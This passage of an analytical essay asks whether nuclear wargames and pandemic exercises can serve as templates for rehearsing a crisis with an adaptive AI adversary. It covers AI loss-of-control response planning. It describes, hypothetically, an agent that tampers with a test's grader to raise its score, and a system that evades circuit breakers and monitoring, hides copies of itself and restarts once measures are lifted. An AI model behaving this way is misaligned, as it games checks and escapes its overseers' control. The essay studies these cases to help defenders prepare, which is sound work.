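# Nuclear and pandemic exercises as templates for a crisis with an adaptive AI adversary

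## What nuclear and pandemic exercises take as given

In a crisis exercise, people practise making decisions in a fictional emergency. American strategists have rehearsed nuclear crises since the 1950s, and since about 2000 public health specialists have done the same for epidemics, often ones started by an attacker. In both fields the organisers decide in advance what the threat's goals are, what it can do, how the players will first learn of it, how fast it moves, and how to tell whether a countermeasure has worked. Some organisers now use the same designs to rehearse a crisis in which the threat is an AI system that may plan, conceal its actions and change its behaviour in response to the players. How well the designs suit this kind of crisis depends on how much they rely on what the organisers decided in advance.

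### How an exercise runs

The organisers first write a scenario, which describes the fictional world at the start and outlines what will happen in it. Players then take roles, usually close to jobs they hold or have held. In each turn, the players receive information, argue about it and decide, and then the fictional clock jumps ahead by hours, days or weeks. The organisers also feed in injects, which are pieces of scripted news or evidence such as an intelligence memo or a television clip. Some injects depend on what the players have just done, while others arrive at a set time whatever the players do. When most injects are fixed in this way, the players have less influence than they may think.

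An exercise needs an adjudicator, a person, rule or computer model that decides whether a move works. In military games, this is usually a control group called the white cell. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, describe how the white cell hurriedly takes in each team's orders between rounds and uses them to build the next round. To do this, it needs a ground truth, meaning the facts about the threat that the organisers treat as settled when they judge moves, even if the players never learn them. If a team asks how many missiles the other side has left, for example, the organisers need to have a number. That number must also be believable, because players who find a scenario implausible start to argue with it and stop playing.

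Immediately after an exercise, everyone shares first impressions in what people in Washington call a "hot wash", according to Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school. The organisers later write an after-action report describing what happened and how they interpret it. Panda and Reddie think the debrief is essential because, when a game runs only once or twice, there is more to learn from how and why the players made their decisions than from the decisions themselves.

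Tabletop exercises and wargames are two recurring formats. In a tabletop exercise, people discuss a scenario, usually in a few timed turns, and nobody has to play the threat. In a wargame, opposing sides make moves and the outcome depends on both. The person or team playing the opponent is called Red, and the side with most of the players is usually called Blue. Practitioners use the terms loosely. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's web page for *Dark Winter*, a smallpox exercise, has the heading "Tabletop Exercise", but further down the organisers call it a "senior-level war game". The formats differ in whether anyone in the room can respond to the players' moves. In a wargame, Red can find a way around a clever defence, whereas in a tabletop exercise the organisers have usually written the threat's response in advance. A human Red is useful partly because, as the strategist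 Thomas Schelling remarked, nobody can list the things that would never occur to him.

Organisers run games to teach people or to answer a question. Panda and Reddie add that the analytical kind may explore a new problem once or repeat the same game many times to draw inferences from the pattern. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) argues for repeated "experimental" wargames with simplified mechanics, so that researchers can vary one thing, play dozens or hundreds of rounds more than a traditional game allows, and trace cause and effect. Nuclear planners rely on games because there has been no nuclear war between states to observe. But a game produces evidence about its players. It cannot show whether the missile accuracy or infection rate in the ground truth was right, because the organisers used that same figure to work out the results.

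### Proud Prophet, 1983

Schelling, an economist, ran wargames in the 1950s and early 1960s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that did much of its early work for the Air Force. He wanted to hold a superpower crisis exercise during the Kennedy presidency, but the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, opposed it. In November 1981 he discussed the idea with President Reagan's secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General David Jones, who were more receptive. The exercise was meant to test existing war plans, above all those for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis, with the secretary and the chairman personally involved.

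The result was Proud Prophet, a top-secret global game in which both sides could choose their moves freely. The Pentagon has released the after-action report only with heavy redactions, so in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, Frank Jones of the U.S. Army War College reconstructs the game from a book by Paul Bracken, its chronicler; an interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create and run it; and a newspaper article. The outline is clear enough, but the details of play rest on the accounts of very few people.

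Preparation took a year and a half and included a test simulation and a separate game on industrial mobilisation. Play began on 13 June 1983 and ran around the clock on twelve days within a seven-week span. Several hundred people from the armed services, the military commands, the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department took part. Weinberger and General John Vessey, Jones's successor as chairman, secretly made Blue's final decisions. Karber and a retired Air Force general stood in for them because Weinberger feared that players would behave differently if they knew of his part, and that a leak would reach Moscow at a tense time.

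Red, made up of Defense Department staff, intelligence analysts and others, played the Soviet Union and worked from Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. It tried to break through NATO's front in West Germany and struck at air bases and reinforcements to support that attack. Neither side's leaders wanted a nuclear war. Blue could misjudge how far Red would go, but it could take for granted what kind of adversary Red was and that Red cared about the survival of its own forces and cities.

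Blue had something like a script of its own. NATO's 1967 doctrine provided for direct defence first, then deliberate escalation, and finally a "general nuclear response" against nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, cities and industry. Blue also had a modified but realistic version of the actual American plan for nuclear war.

Schelling directed the control team, whose members acted as umpires. They managed the scenario, kept the play going and judged what each action achieved. Much of this must have been work that staff officers know how to do. At one point, Red used chemical weapons against NATO air bases to reduce the number of aircraft that could fly against Soviet armour. An umpire can roughly estimate the effect of such an attack from the number of sorties a base flies in a day and the time crews lose in protective suits.

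According to Karber and the newspaper account, the war began with a Soviet biological agent in Bonn. NATO took four days to identify the source, then took up defensive positions along the whole West German border. The Warsaw Pact attacked. NATO held, but its position near the Dutch and Belgian border grew precarious, and the chemical strikes on the air bases followed. When Pact forces started to break through, Weinberger ordered the limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. Red responded in kind to stop reinforcements from the rear. The front stabilised for a time, but both sides then used theatre nuclear weapons, which have longer range and larger effects. These strikes wrecked ports, bridges and other infrastructure across Western and Central Europe.

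Throughout, the two sides explained their actions to each other over a hotline, and neither believed the other. They began using strategic weapons against military targets, including a Soviet naval base on the Baltic, and the strikes also damaged cities. The fighting spread to Hawaii, Alaska and American allies in Asia. With Western Europe and Poland in ruins, Blue had gone through the first two stages of NATO's doctrine, and Weinberger ordered the last. Half a billion people died in the game. Rautenbach quotes its final message: "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here."

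Long before anyone proposed having an AI system play Red, nuclear games included an opponent that reacted in ways the defenders had not expected. In Proud Prophet, Blue's planners had assumed that the Soviets would stop after a limited nuclear strike and accept a ceasefire. The people playing Red were free to choose their response, and they retaliated massively. The organisers observed in the after-action report that signals which seem simple and clear to one side are hard for the other to understand, even in a game.

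Red's freedom still had limits. It chose its moves from a known stock of weapons and pursued an aim that Blue could name, and the umpires could work out the damage. The Soviet Union that surprised Blue was also an American team's reading of Soviet plans, so the game showed with certainty only that Americans disagreed about how Moscow would behave. That was worth knowing, but it depended on having people who had spent their careers studying the opponent and could play its part.

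### Dark Winter, 2001

Players in pandemic exercises face a very different kind of opponent. Dark Winter took place at Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington on 22 and 23 June 2001. Four organisations ran it, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) write in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that the exercise was meant to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face after a bioterrorist attack with a highly contagious disease. Twelve people who held or had held high office played the National Security Council. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. They sat at a table in an amphitheatre while several dozen observers watched.

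*Dark Winter* (2001), a public script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, contains everything the organisers gave the players except the text of the video clips. It omits what the players said and decided. The script covers three council meetings, on 9, 15 and 22 December of a fictional 2002. The players received information through briefings, memos to individual players, newspaper summaries and five television clips.

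The council is meeting to discuss Iraqi troops on the Kuwaiti border when the president announces that the Centers for Disease Control has confirmed at least one case of smallpox in Oklahoma City. That one laboratory result is enough to show that there is a crisis and very nearly what kind. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so the president can immediately tell the council that someone has presumably released it. By the end of the first situation briefing, there are 20 confirmed cases in Oklahoma and 30 suspected cases there and in Georgia and Pennsylvania.

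The briefers then describe the disease in numbers. A person shows no symptoms for 9 to 17 days after exposure, 14 on average. The patient is contagious from the onset of the rash until the scabs heal, about two weeks. There is no treatment, and at least 30 per cent of patients die. Vaccination prevents death if given within three or four days of exposure. About 80 per cent of Americans are susceptible, and the country holds 12 million doses of vaccine. In past outbreaks a single case infected 13 to 20 others, and the briefers expect a mobile population with little immunity to help the disease spread.

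All this gives the players a real problem to argue over. At the first meeting they received three options for the vaccine, each with its price in doses:

| Vaccination policy | Doses left of 12 million |
|---|---|
| Contacts of patients and key personnel only, with a reserve for the military | 8.9 million |
| All residents of the three affected cities, the military reserve, and supplies to new states as cases appear | 6.1 million |
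| All residents of the three cities, the military reserve, and supplies to every state at once | 1.4 million |

They could also make isolation compulsory or leave it voluntary, restrict travel, put the National Guard under federal control, and decide what to tell the public. They could continue or halt the deployment to the Gulf, and a memo set out three options for it, with the number of days each would take (5, 21 or 14) and the risk that would remain. In the last meeting they had to consider how certain they must be of the attacker's identity before striking back.

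The players could not change the course of the disease between meetings. The script has only one set of slides for each date, with 2,000 cases in 15 states and 300 dead on 15 December, and 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 dead on 22 December. The vaccine supply was also fixed. Whatever the players preferred on 9 December, they had 1.25 million doses left at the briefing six days later. The briefing attributed the drop to political pressure since the last meeting. A million doses had gone to each of the first three states and half a million to each of twelve others, in addition to 1.75 million for the armed forces and the National Guard. The designers may have adjusted some figures overnight, but the script contains no branches. *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002), the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the exercise, describes the players watching "helplessly" as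 the epidemic spread, which is a fair description judging by the script.

Dark Winter's script was rigid for a reason. Pitt Med describes the exercise as an attempt to shock influential people with a plausible scenario for which the country was unprepared. It would not have shocked them if the right vaccination policy had halted the outbreak by the second meeting. Tara O'Toole, one of the exercise's principal designers, told the magazine that it had "succeeded magnificently".

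Behind the printed case counts stood a simple model. The third briefing projected 3,000 cases at the end of the first generation of infection on 17 December, 30,000 on 3 January, 300,000 on 20 January and 3 million on 6 February, with a third as many deaths each time. A generation here is one round of transmission, from patients to the people they infect, and it lasts 17 days. The total multiplies by ten in each round, so that after generation *g*:

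total cases = 3,000 × 10^(*g* − 1)

The presenter's notes call these numbers "highly speculative". Scientific American reported that many scientists found the scenario too extreme, especially its assumption that each patient infects ten others. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) assumes three. Starting from 100 infected people, it finds that vaccination combined with quarantining a quarter of symptomatic patients each day could stop an outbreak at about 4,200 cases, though this would take a year and vaccination would have to cut transmission by at least a third. *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12 more*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, covers a study that estimated four to six infections per case, rising to ten to twelve in hospitals and among poor,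 crowded populations. The study attributed the higher figures in the literature, from ten to twenty, to atypical outbreaks.

With a transmission factor of three instead of ten, the Dark Winter projection's total for 6 February would have been 81,000 rather than the 3 million the players saw. The critics and the designers disagreed about the factor's value, but they agreed that it was a constant, that it should be estimated from old outbreak records, and that isolation and vaccination would lower it. None of them had to consider a virus that learned of the vaccination plan and changed how it spread in response.

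The attackers in Dark Winter are people, who could learn of the council's plans, but no one plays them. They appear half an hour before the end, in anonymous letters to three newspapers. The letters demand that American forces leave Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf within a week and threaten further attacks with anthrax, plague and smallpox. Each includes a genetic fingerprint of the smallpox strain as proof. Like the exercise's other injects, the letters are scripted, and they would have arrived whatever the council had done about vaccines.

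Clade X, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held in Washington on 15 May 2018, had a similar structure. Its stated aim was to illustrate the high-level decisions and policies that the United States and the world would need in a severe pandemic. In the scenario, people released the pathogen, which then spread according to a model. The release came before the players had any decisions to make, so they were responding only to the disease. Clade X and Dark Winter are useful borderline cases because each story includes an adversary able to adapt, but the designers did not need to simulate one.

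### What each template fixes

The set of things that a type of exercise fixes in advance can be called its template. Five of them recur in both traditions.

| | Nuclear wargame (Proud Prophet) | Pandemic exercise (Dark Winter) |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Red wants to win a war in Europe and follows Soviet plans as American experts understand them | The virus has none; the attackers' demands come in a scripted letter |
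| Capabilities | Known types of conventional, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Known incubation period, death rate and routes of infection |
| First signs | A biological attack on Bonn, with its source established in four days, then an invasion | One laboratory-confirmed case of a disease that no longer exists in nature |
| Speed | The pace at which armies, aircraft and missiles move | One generation of infection every 17 days |
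| Rules of outcome | Umpires judge each move, largely from known effects of weapons | Cases multiply tenfold per generation; the script supplies the totals |

Some of these entries are firmer than others. The nuclear template is stronger on first signs than Proud Prophet alone suggests, because in practice governments also have sensors that watch for missile launches. It is weaker on rules of outcome. Schelling's umpires could estimate what a warhead does to a port, but nobody had data on what leaders do after the tenth warhead, so the game relied on its players for that. Smallpox had a long record of real outbreaks, but specialists' estimates of how fast it would spread still differed by a factor of three or more.

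Organisers can fix an exercise's assumptions on thin evidence. The designer of an AI exercise could likewise specify the system's goals, its capabilities and a countermeasure that will work against it. The exercise would run smoothly, but the players might not practise anything they could use. Dark Winter's council learned about vaccine shortages, which would have been a problem whether the transmission rate was five or ten. But if the designer of an AI exercise is wrong about the system's goals or about whether a shutdown would work, the players may have rehearsed the wrong response altogether.

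An adaptive adversary is an opponent that chooses its next action in response to what the defenders do. The thesis to test is that an AI system of this kind casts doubt on all five rows of the table at once. Its goals may be unclear even to the company that built it. Experts may disagree about its capabilities, and it may have reason to hide them. No body has agreed on what observation would mark the start of the crisis. The system's speed may depend on how much computing power it can reach and on how the defenders behave. Adjudicators also have no equivalent of the long record of outbreaks or the tables of weapons effects to help them judge whether a countermeasure succeeds. Each of these claims could be wrong even if the others hold. The Red team in Proud Prophet already adapted, and Dark Winter's players spent two weeks of fictional time without knowing who had attacked them, so a difficulty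 that appears in an AI exercise may not be new.

The gravest outcome such an exercise can portray is loss of control. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts, defines this as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The system does not have to be hostile or have any particular goal. The definition also excludes many serious incidents. If an AI system broke into a hospital's network and its operators shut it down the same afternoon, it would have caused a crisis, perhaps a deadly one, but not a loss of control.

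## How an opponent that plans differs from a hazard with fixed odds

In the smallpox model of Meltzer and colleagues, vaccination and quarantine can end an outbreak even though the virus still spreads by the same routes and at the same stage of the illness. An opponent that plans may change its behaviour in response to a defence, and the organisers of an exercise then have to work out how.

### What counts as adaptation

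Let *d* stand for any defence the players might choose, and *a* for any action open to the threat. A hazard has fixed odds if the chance of each action is the same under every defence:

P(*a* | *d*) = P(*a*)

Earthquakes are a hazard with fixed odds. Stronger buildings save lives, but as the US National Research Council points out in *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management* (2008), they don't change the odds of an earthquake of a given intensity.

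The equation can fail even for a flood, which does not plan. If one town raises its river bank, more water goes over the opposite bank. Adaptation also requires a process that favours whichever actions work against the defence in place. Selection is one such process, and planning by people or software is another.

A virus adapts through selection. Mutations arise whether or not they help against a vaccine, but the variants that the vaccine stops less well leave more copies, and after enough generations they become the common ones. This takes time, many copies and contact with the defence, so a vaccine exerts no selection until it is used.

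People can plan an attack around the government's drug stockpile. The council's example is a terrorist who creates a strain of anthrax that resists the stockpiled antibiotic. Bacteria can also become resistant during treatment, through selection, and the resulting strain might be much the same. But the terrorist has his strain ready before the first patient falls ill, because he has read about the stockpile.

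A terrorist may also give up on a weapon altogether. By 2008 the council thought a smallpox attack unlikely, partly because the United States had prepared for one so publicly. The country now held plenty of vaccine, and the disease progresses slowly and is easy to diagnose, so a rational terrorist would probably prefer something about as difficult and more damaging. If the council was right, buying more vaccine made the attack less attractive, which none of the Dark Winter players' policies could do in the script. It may also have led terrorists to choose a weapon that nobody had rehearsed against.

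Software counts as planning here if it predicts what each of its options would lead to, given the defence, and takes the one that best serves its objective. It need not be hostile or have anything like human desires. A defender calculating expected losses can treat such a program and a human planner alike. However, the defender can find out different things about each, and software can run as many copies. Selection can then operate alongside planning, because the copies that defenders fail to find keep running.

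A threat that plans, unlike one that changes only through selection, can respond to a defence it has not yet met. An exercise that starts with the first attack may therefore start too late, because by then the opponent has chosen its method with the players' known plans in mind.

### The quarrel over the bioterrorism risk assessment

American officials argued about whether fixed odds could describe terrorists before anyone had the same argument about AI. A 2004 presidential directive told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. The Battelle Memorial Institute carried out the first assessment for DHS in 2006 and ranked 28 biological agents by risk. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that traces an attack from the decision to attack through to the casualties, with a probability at each branch. Engineers use event trees to study how reactors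 fail. In this one, experts also supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions, such as which target and pathogen to choose.

At the department's request, the National Research Council set up a committee to review the method. In its September 2008 report, the committee objected above all to how the method treated those decisions. If the adversary is intelligent and resourceful, it wrote, the probability that he takes a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the report, adds that the probabilities of the terrorists' choices did not depend on how much harm each choice would do. If the government had bought enough vaccine to make anthrax nearly harmless, the terrorists in the model would still have chosen anthrax as often as before, unless someone had gone back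 to the experts for new numbers.

The committee also wanted the department to remove the part of the tree that dealt with repeated attacks. It believed a first attack would change all the assumptions and values, so the earlier analysis would no longer apply. This is a problem for exercise designers, who have to carry their assumptions from one turn to the next.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five members of the committee for a wider audience, applies the department's method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its using aircraft as the weapon. Multiplying these together and then by the number of deaths would have produced a figure so small that the risk looked insignificant. The example is vivid but proves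 less than the anthrax case, because almost any particular attack is improbable in advance, and an estimate of a small expected loss isn't wrong just because the attack later happens. The method's error is to keep the same probabilities after the defences have changed.

DHS (2008) disputed the verdict in a review of the committee's draft. It argued that specialists disagreed about whether event trees suit terrorism, and that this disagreement did not justify discarding a whole assessment. It also said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions. According to DHS, committee member Stephen Pollock had defended this possibility at a meeting in February 2007. The department also criticized the proposed replacements for assuming that an attacker knows which early choices will ultimately cause the most harm.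 It said that even the American government could not always predict this after a decade of modelling, and that a realistic model would need data on the harm terrorists *expect* to cause, but no such data existed.

The department had a point that a good analyst can build an opponent's cunning into a single number, but that number holds only for the defences the analyst had in mind, and the government wanted the assessment to help it choose between defences. The objection to assuming an all-knowing attacker is stronger, and the council had largely conceded it by calling its own model "very conservative". A defender who prepares for the worst attack will sometimes spend money guarding against attacks that no real opponent would think of or manage to carry out. When the final report came out, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

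The council had offered three replacements. The first keeps the event tree but assumes that the terrorist chooses the branch with the highest expected damage at each decision. In the second, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever those investments made available. The third is a game-theoretic model that solves many versions of the contest, each with randomly drawn consequences, and counts how often each decision is best.

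The council also called TOPOFF 3 the most comprehensive terrorism response exercise ever conducted in the United States, yet its defenders were responding to attacks that the organisers had scripted. The council recommended adding people to play the terrorists, as a fairly cheap way for officials to learn what they had overlooked. It warned, though, that such role-playing reveals weaknesses but does not show how to divide a budget among them.

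### Two sites and one defence

A small invented example shows how much the choice of method can matter. A defender has two sites. A successful attack on site A would cost 100, in whatever unit the defender uses to count harm, and one on site B would cost 60. The defender can protect only one. An attack succeeds with probability 0.8 at an unprotected site and 0.2 at a protected one, which gives four expected losses:

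| | Opponent attacks A | Opponent attacks B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender protects A | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.8 × 60 = 48 |
| Defender protects B | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.2 × 60 = 12 |

Suppose experts estimate a probability of 0.7 for an attack on A and 0.3 for an attack on B. The average loss is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 48 = 28.4 if the defender protects A and 59.6 if the defender protects B, so the defender protects A and plans for a loss of 28.4.

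An opponent that sees the defence and wants to do as much harm as possible will attack B. The expected loss is then 48, well above the planned figure, even though the defender correctly estimated the value of both sites and the strength of the defence. Protecting B openly would be worse, because the opponent would attack A, for an expected loss of 80.

The defender can do better by keeping the choice secret and making it at random. If *p* is the probability of protecting A, the expected losses are:

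attack on A: 20*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 − 60*p*

attack on B: 48*p* + 12(1 − *p*) = 12 + 36*p*

The expected losses from an attack on either site are equal when *p* is about 0.708. The defender then expects to lose 37.5 whichever site the opponent attacks, whether it wants money, revenge or a high score on some test.

By the same calculation, an opponent that wants to do the most harm and cannot see the defence should attack A with probability 0.375 and B with probability 0.625. The experts expected the reverse, with A, the more valuable site, as the more likely target. The analysis itself produces the probabilities here, as the council wanted, and they favour B because the defender will usually be protecting A.

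The random plan depends on the opponent not knowing which site is protected. If the opponent finds out each time, the defender loses 57.3 on average, more than by openly protecting A. The National Research Council assumed that nobody could hide a major investment in biodefence, and noted that some of the department's efforts were easy to follow on the web and in the press. It thought the ability to limit damage after an attack was easier to conceal, and worth concealing if knowing about it would change which attack looked best to the opponent. An organisation facing an AI system that may be reading its email has reason to doubt that it can hide either its investments or its ability to limit damage.

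### Beliefs about the opponent

The cap of 37.5 on the expected loss comes from assuming nothing about what the opponent wants, so it can be higher than necessary. If the defender knew the opponent would attack B no matter what, it could protect B and expect to lose only 12. Most defenders know something about their opponent, but not enough to be certain of its target.

A method for using such partial knowledge emerged around the time of the council's review. David Banks, who sat on the committee and co-wrote the article with Parnell, worked on it with David Rios Insua and Jesus Rios. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) describes it as a combination of statistical risk analysis and game theory. The analyst takes one side, usually the defender's. She writes down her beliefs about what the opponent values, what it can do, how likely it thinks various outcomes are,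 and what kind of strategic reasoning it uses, as Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2022) explain in an overview also called *Adversarial risk analysis*. Then she solves the problem from the opponent's position. Because she is unsure of these beliefs, she gets a probability for each action the opponent might take.

Standard game theory usually assumes that both sides know the structure of the game and know that the other knows it. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009) call this unrealistic in the slides for a talk on counterterrorism. They also ask what a defender should do when a game has several equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. Adversarial risk analysis allows for opponents who don't reason as game theorists would. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) includes one who behaves at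 random.

In the two-site example, the defender might assign a probability of 0.5 to an opponent that sees the defence and does as much harm as it can, 0.3 to one that is set on attacking A, and 0.2 to one that picks a site at random. If the defender openly protects A, the opponent attacks B with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If it openly protects B, the opponent attacks A with probability 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. The odds now depend on the defence, unlike the experts' fixed 0.7 and 0.3. Openly protecting A results in an average harm of 36.8, slightly less than under the secret random plan.

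That gain of 0.7 comes with a risk. If the opponent is the most harmful kind, openly protecting A leads to a loss of 48, whereas the random plan would have limited it to 37.5. A defender with years of intelligence on a terrorist group might accept that risk. But it's hard to see how a defender could estimate the probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a system whose objective even its developer cannot state.

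### Wrong capabilities and missing targets

The cap is only as reliable as the estimates of what an attack can achieve. Suppose protection leaves an attack with a 0.6 chance of success, but the defender still believes the chance is 0.2 and keeps to the random plan. The expected loss from an attack on A is then 0.708 × 60 + 0.292 × 80, or 65.8, which is 28.3 above the supposed maximum.

Most of that increase comes from the weakness of the protection, since a defender who knew the true figure would always protect A and could still lose 60. Planning on the wrong figure adds only 5.8 to the worst loss, but it also keeps the defender from seeing the rest of the increase. A defender who accepted a risk of 37.5 might have refused one of 60 and closed site A instead.

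An unlisted third site removes the cap. An attack there succeeds with probability 0.8 because the site has no protection, so the expected loss exceeds 37.5 if the site is worth more than about 47. If it is worth 100, the expected loss is 80, and dividing the protection differently between A and B does not reduce it.

In this model, then, misjudging the opponent's capabilities damages the defender's plan more than not knowing its goals. The council noticed something similar in its own models. If the defender is trying to keep deaths down and a terrorist cares about something other than the number of deaths, the defender does better, because the terrorist passes up some of the harm it could have done.

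This holds only for a defender who admits not knowing the opponent's goals. One who was certain that the opponent wanted B would protect B, and would expect to lose 80 if the opponent attacked A. In this model, being confident and wrong about goals leads to a larger loss than the error about the protection. The model also leaves out some uses of knowing an opponent's goals, such as offering it something it wants. Still, organisers of an AI exercise who can't agree on the system's goals can ask what it is able to reach and which defences would work, and plan for the worst answer. How well anyone can measure those capabilities, and who will think of the third site, are separate problems.

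### Worms, test scores and crowds of agents

The definition of adaptation is easy to apply to earthquakes and terrorists but harder to apply to software. A computer worm is a program that copies itself between machines. The simplest kind searches for machines with one particular flaw, and when the owners repair that flaw, it keeps searching and fails. Its odds are fixed, so organisers could model it much as they model smallpox.

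Another worm might carry five ways of breaking in and try the next whenever one fails. What it does depends on the defence, but its author planned all five methods before releasing it, so organisers could cover it with a few branches in the script. If the author is watching and sends out new versions, the author is the adaptive adversary and the worm is a weapon, as smallpox was for the attackers in Dark Winter. A worm that could study its target and devise a sixth method would itself be an adaptive adversary.

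Operators might tell an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself using software tools, to get the highest possible score on a programming test. The agent finds a file containing the answers. When the operators lock the file, it looks for the program that marks the test and alters that instead. The agent is an adaptive adversary because it chooses each action in response to what the operators have done, even though it has nothing against them and no interest in escaping their control. The operators could cancel the test, which might remove its reason to go on, but they have no such option against an opponent that wants the damage itself.

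Many agents that interact without a common plan are the hardest case. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives the example of automated systems that compete for a resource, such as energy or money in a financial market, and use it up before people can step in. He compares one version to a stock-market flash crash. He cites events of January 2026 involving OpenClaw, an AI agent program, and Moltbook, a forum for such agents, as an actual instance of agents coordinating without instructions.

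Such a crowd has no overall plan, though each agent in it may plan. One way to classify the crowd is to see what happens after defenders cut the links between its agents. If the trouble stops, the crowd was close to a fast-moving hazard with fixed odds. But some agents may look for another route to a service they need for their own tasks, and together they could restore the links without any of them meaning to defeat the defence. That looks more like selection than planning, because the routes that work stay in use.

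### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher uses a similar distinction to decide how governments should respond to a loss of control. His paper adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition and sets aside cases in which regaining control is impossible, since no response plan would help with those. He classes the remaining cases as adversarial if an advanced AI system intentionally seeks to undermine human control, and as accidental if the loss results from the way systems and institutions fit together. An accidental loss could occur, for example, when automated systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise, or when a society depends so heavily on AI that it can no longer agree to switch the AI off.

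For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, automatic measures that authorities set up in advance and can reset quickly. He models them on the rule that halts share trading when prices fall too fast, the standards that disconnect parts of an electricity grid when its frequency strays, and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. These work because separating the systems driving the trouble lets it die down. The breaker should also fail safe, so that the systems stay disconnected if it is damaged or tampered with.

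He recommends graduated escalation when an adversary is working against the response. Officials authorise each step deliberately, at higher levels of government for more severe steps, and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. He borrows the idea of a ladder from nuclear strategy, where each rung is a signal to the other side, but uses it mainly to keep the response in proportion and make sure that the right person approves it.

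He sorts both kinds of response into three classes by their cost to society:

| Class | Adversarial: escalation | Accidental: circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious limits on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the system | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points at which a person must approve |
| 1: serious limits | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying access to computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on computing |
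| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

The two columns are less distinct in the lower rows. A regulator has to decide to order a shutdown, so that measure isn't automatic like a trading halt. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for the most severe class because a false alarm would do so much harm. He makes an exception for extreme cases, accidental or adversarial, in which people may no longer be able to carry out the measures themselves.

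His reason for separating the two responses is sound, and the council made the same point about terrorists. An opponent that plans can get around a visible defence, such as a breaker that trips at a known threshold, by staying just below the threshold or going somewhere that has no breaker. But it can also anticipate the steps of a known ladder. If the first rung is closer monitoring and the next is a network shutdown, a system that notices the monitoring is warned of the shutdown and has time to copy itself elsewhere. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has just escaped and still depends on computers that defenders can identify. Climbing the ladder one rung at a time during that period could waste the best chance to stop it.

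The agent pursuing a test score also falls between his categories. It doesn't seek to undermine human control for its own sake, so by his definition it might count as an accident. Yet it works around each countermeasure, and his argument for escalation rests on that behavior. Whether a system adapts seems a better guide to choosing a response than what it intends, and may also be easier for defenders to observe. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the categories overlap somewhat, and he lists as one of his paper's limitations that it does not explain how to tell them apart during an incident.

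An adversary also makes the crisis harder to end. Smallpox has a known incubation period, so several weeks without a new case would be good evidence that an outbreak was over. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that has hidden copies of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that follows the news and restarts the system when governments relax their measures. Several quiet weeks would then give players little evidence that the crisis was over, and lifting the measures too early would start it again.

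### Where the pandemic template still fits

A pandemic exercise is a good model for a crisis without a planning opponent, such as the simple worm or the crowd of agents whose activity subsides once defenders cut its links. Organisers can describe the spread with a transmission rate and treat a circuit breaker like a quarantine, which lowers that rate. They should keep the model simple. The National Research Council found that the epidemic model DHS was using had more detail than the data on any pathogen on its list could support. Nobody has even that much data on failures that spread between AI systems, so it makes more sense to run the scenario at several rates than to refine one.

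The template also suits large parts of a crisis with an adaptive adversary. If players shut down networks or power stations to contain an AI system, they interrupt supplies of food and medicine and endanger patients who rely on electrical equipment. Gruetzemacher expects damage of this kind from any serious containment measure. A hospital's generator runs out of fuel at the same rate whatever the AI system is trying to achieve. Organisers can script these effects as Dark Winter's designers scripted the vaccine shortage, and players can usefully practise sharing out the remaining supplies.

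In Clade X, the attackers had finished before play began. An AI exercise can copy that design if the scenario starts after the operators have destroyed every copy of the system, leaving the players to deal only with the damage. If a copy may still be running, the script has to allow for its response. Dark Winter's organisers wrote its second turn in advance. Organisers who want to do the same for an AI exercise need a reason to believe that the system would have acted the same way if the players had shut down a different data centre.

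## An opponent whose goals nobody knows

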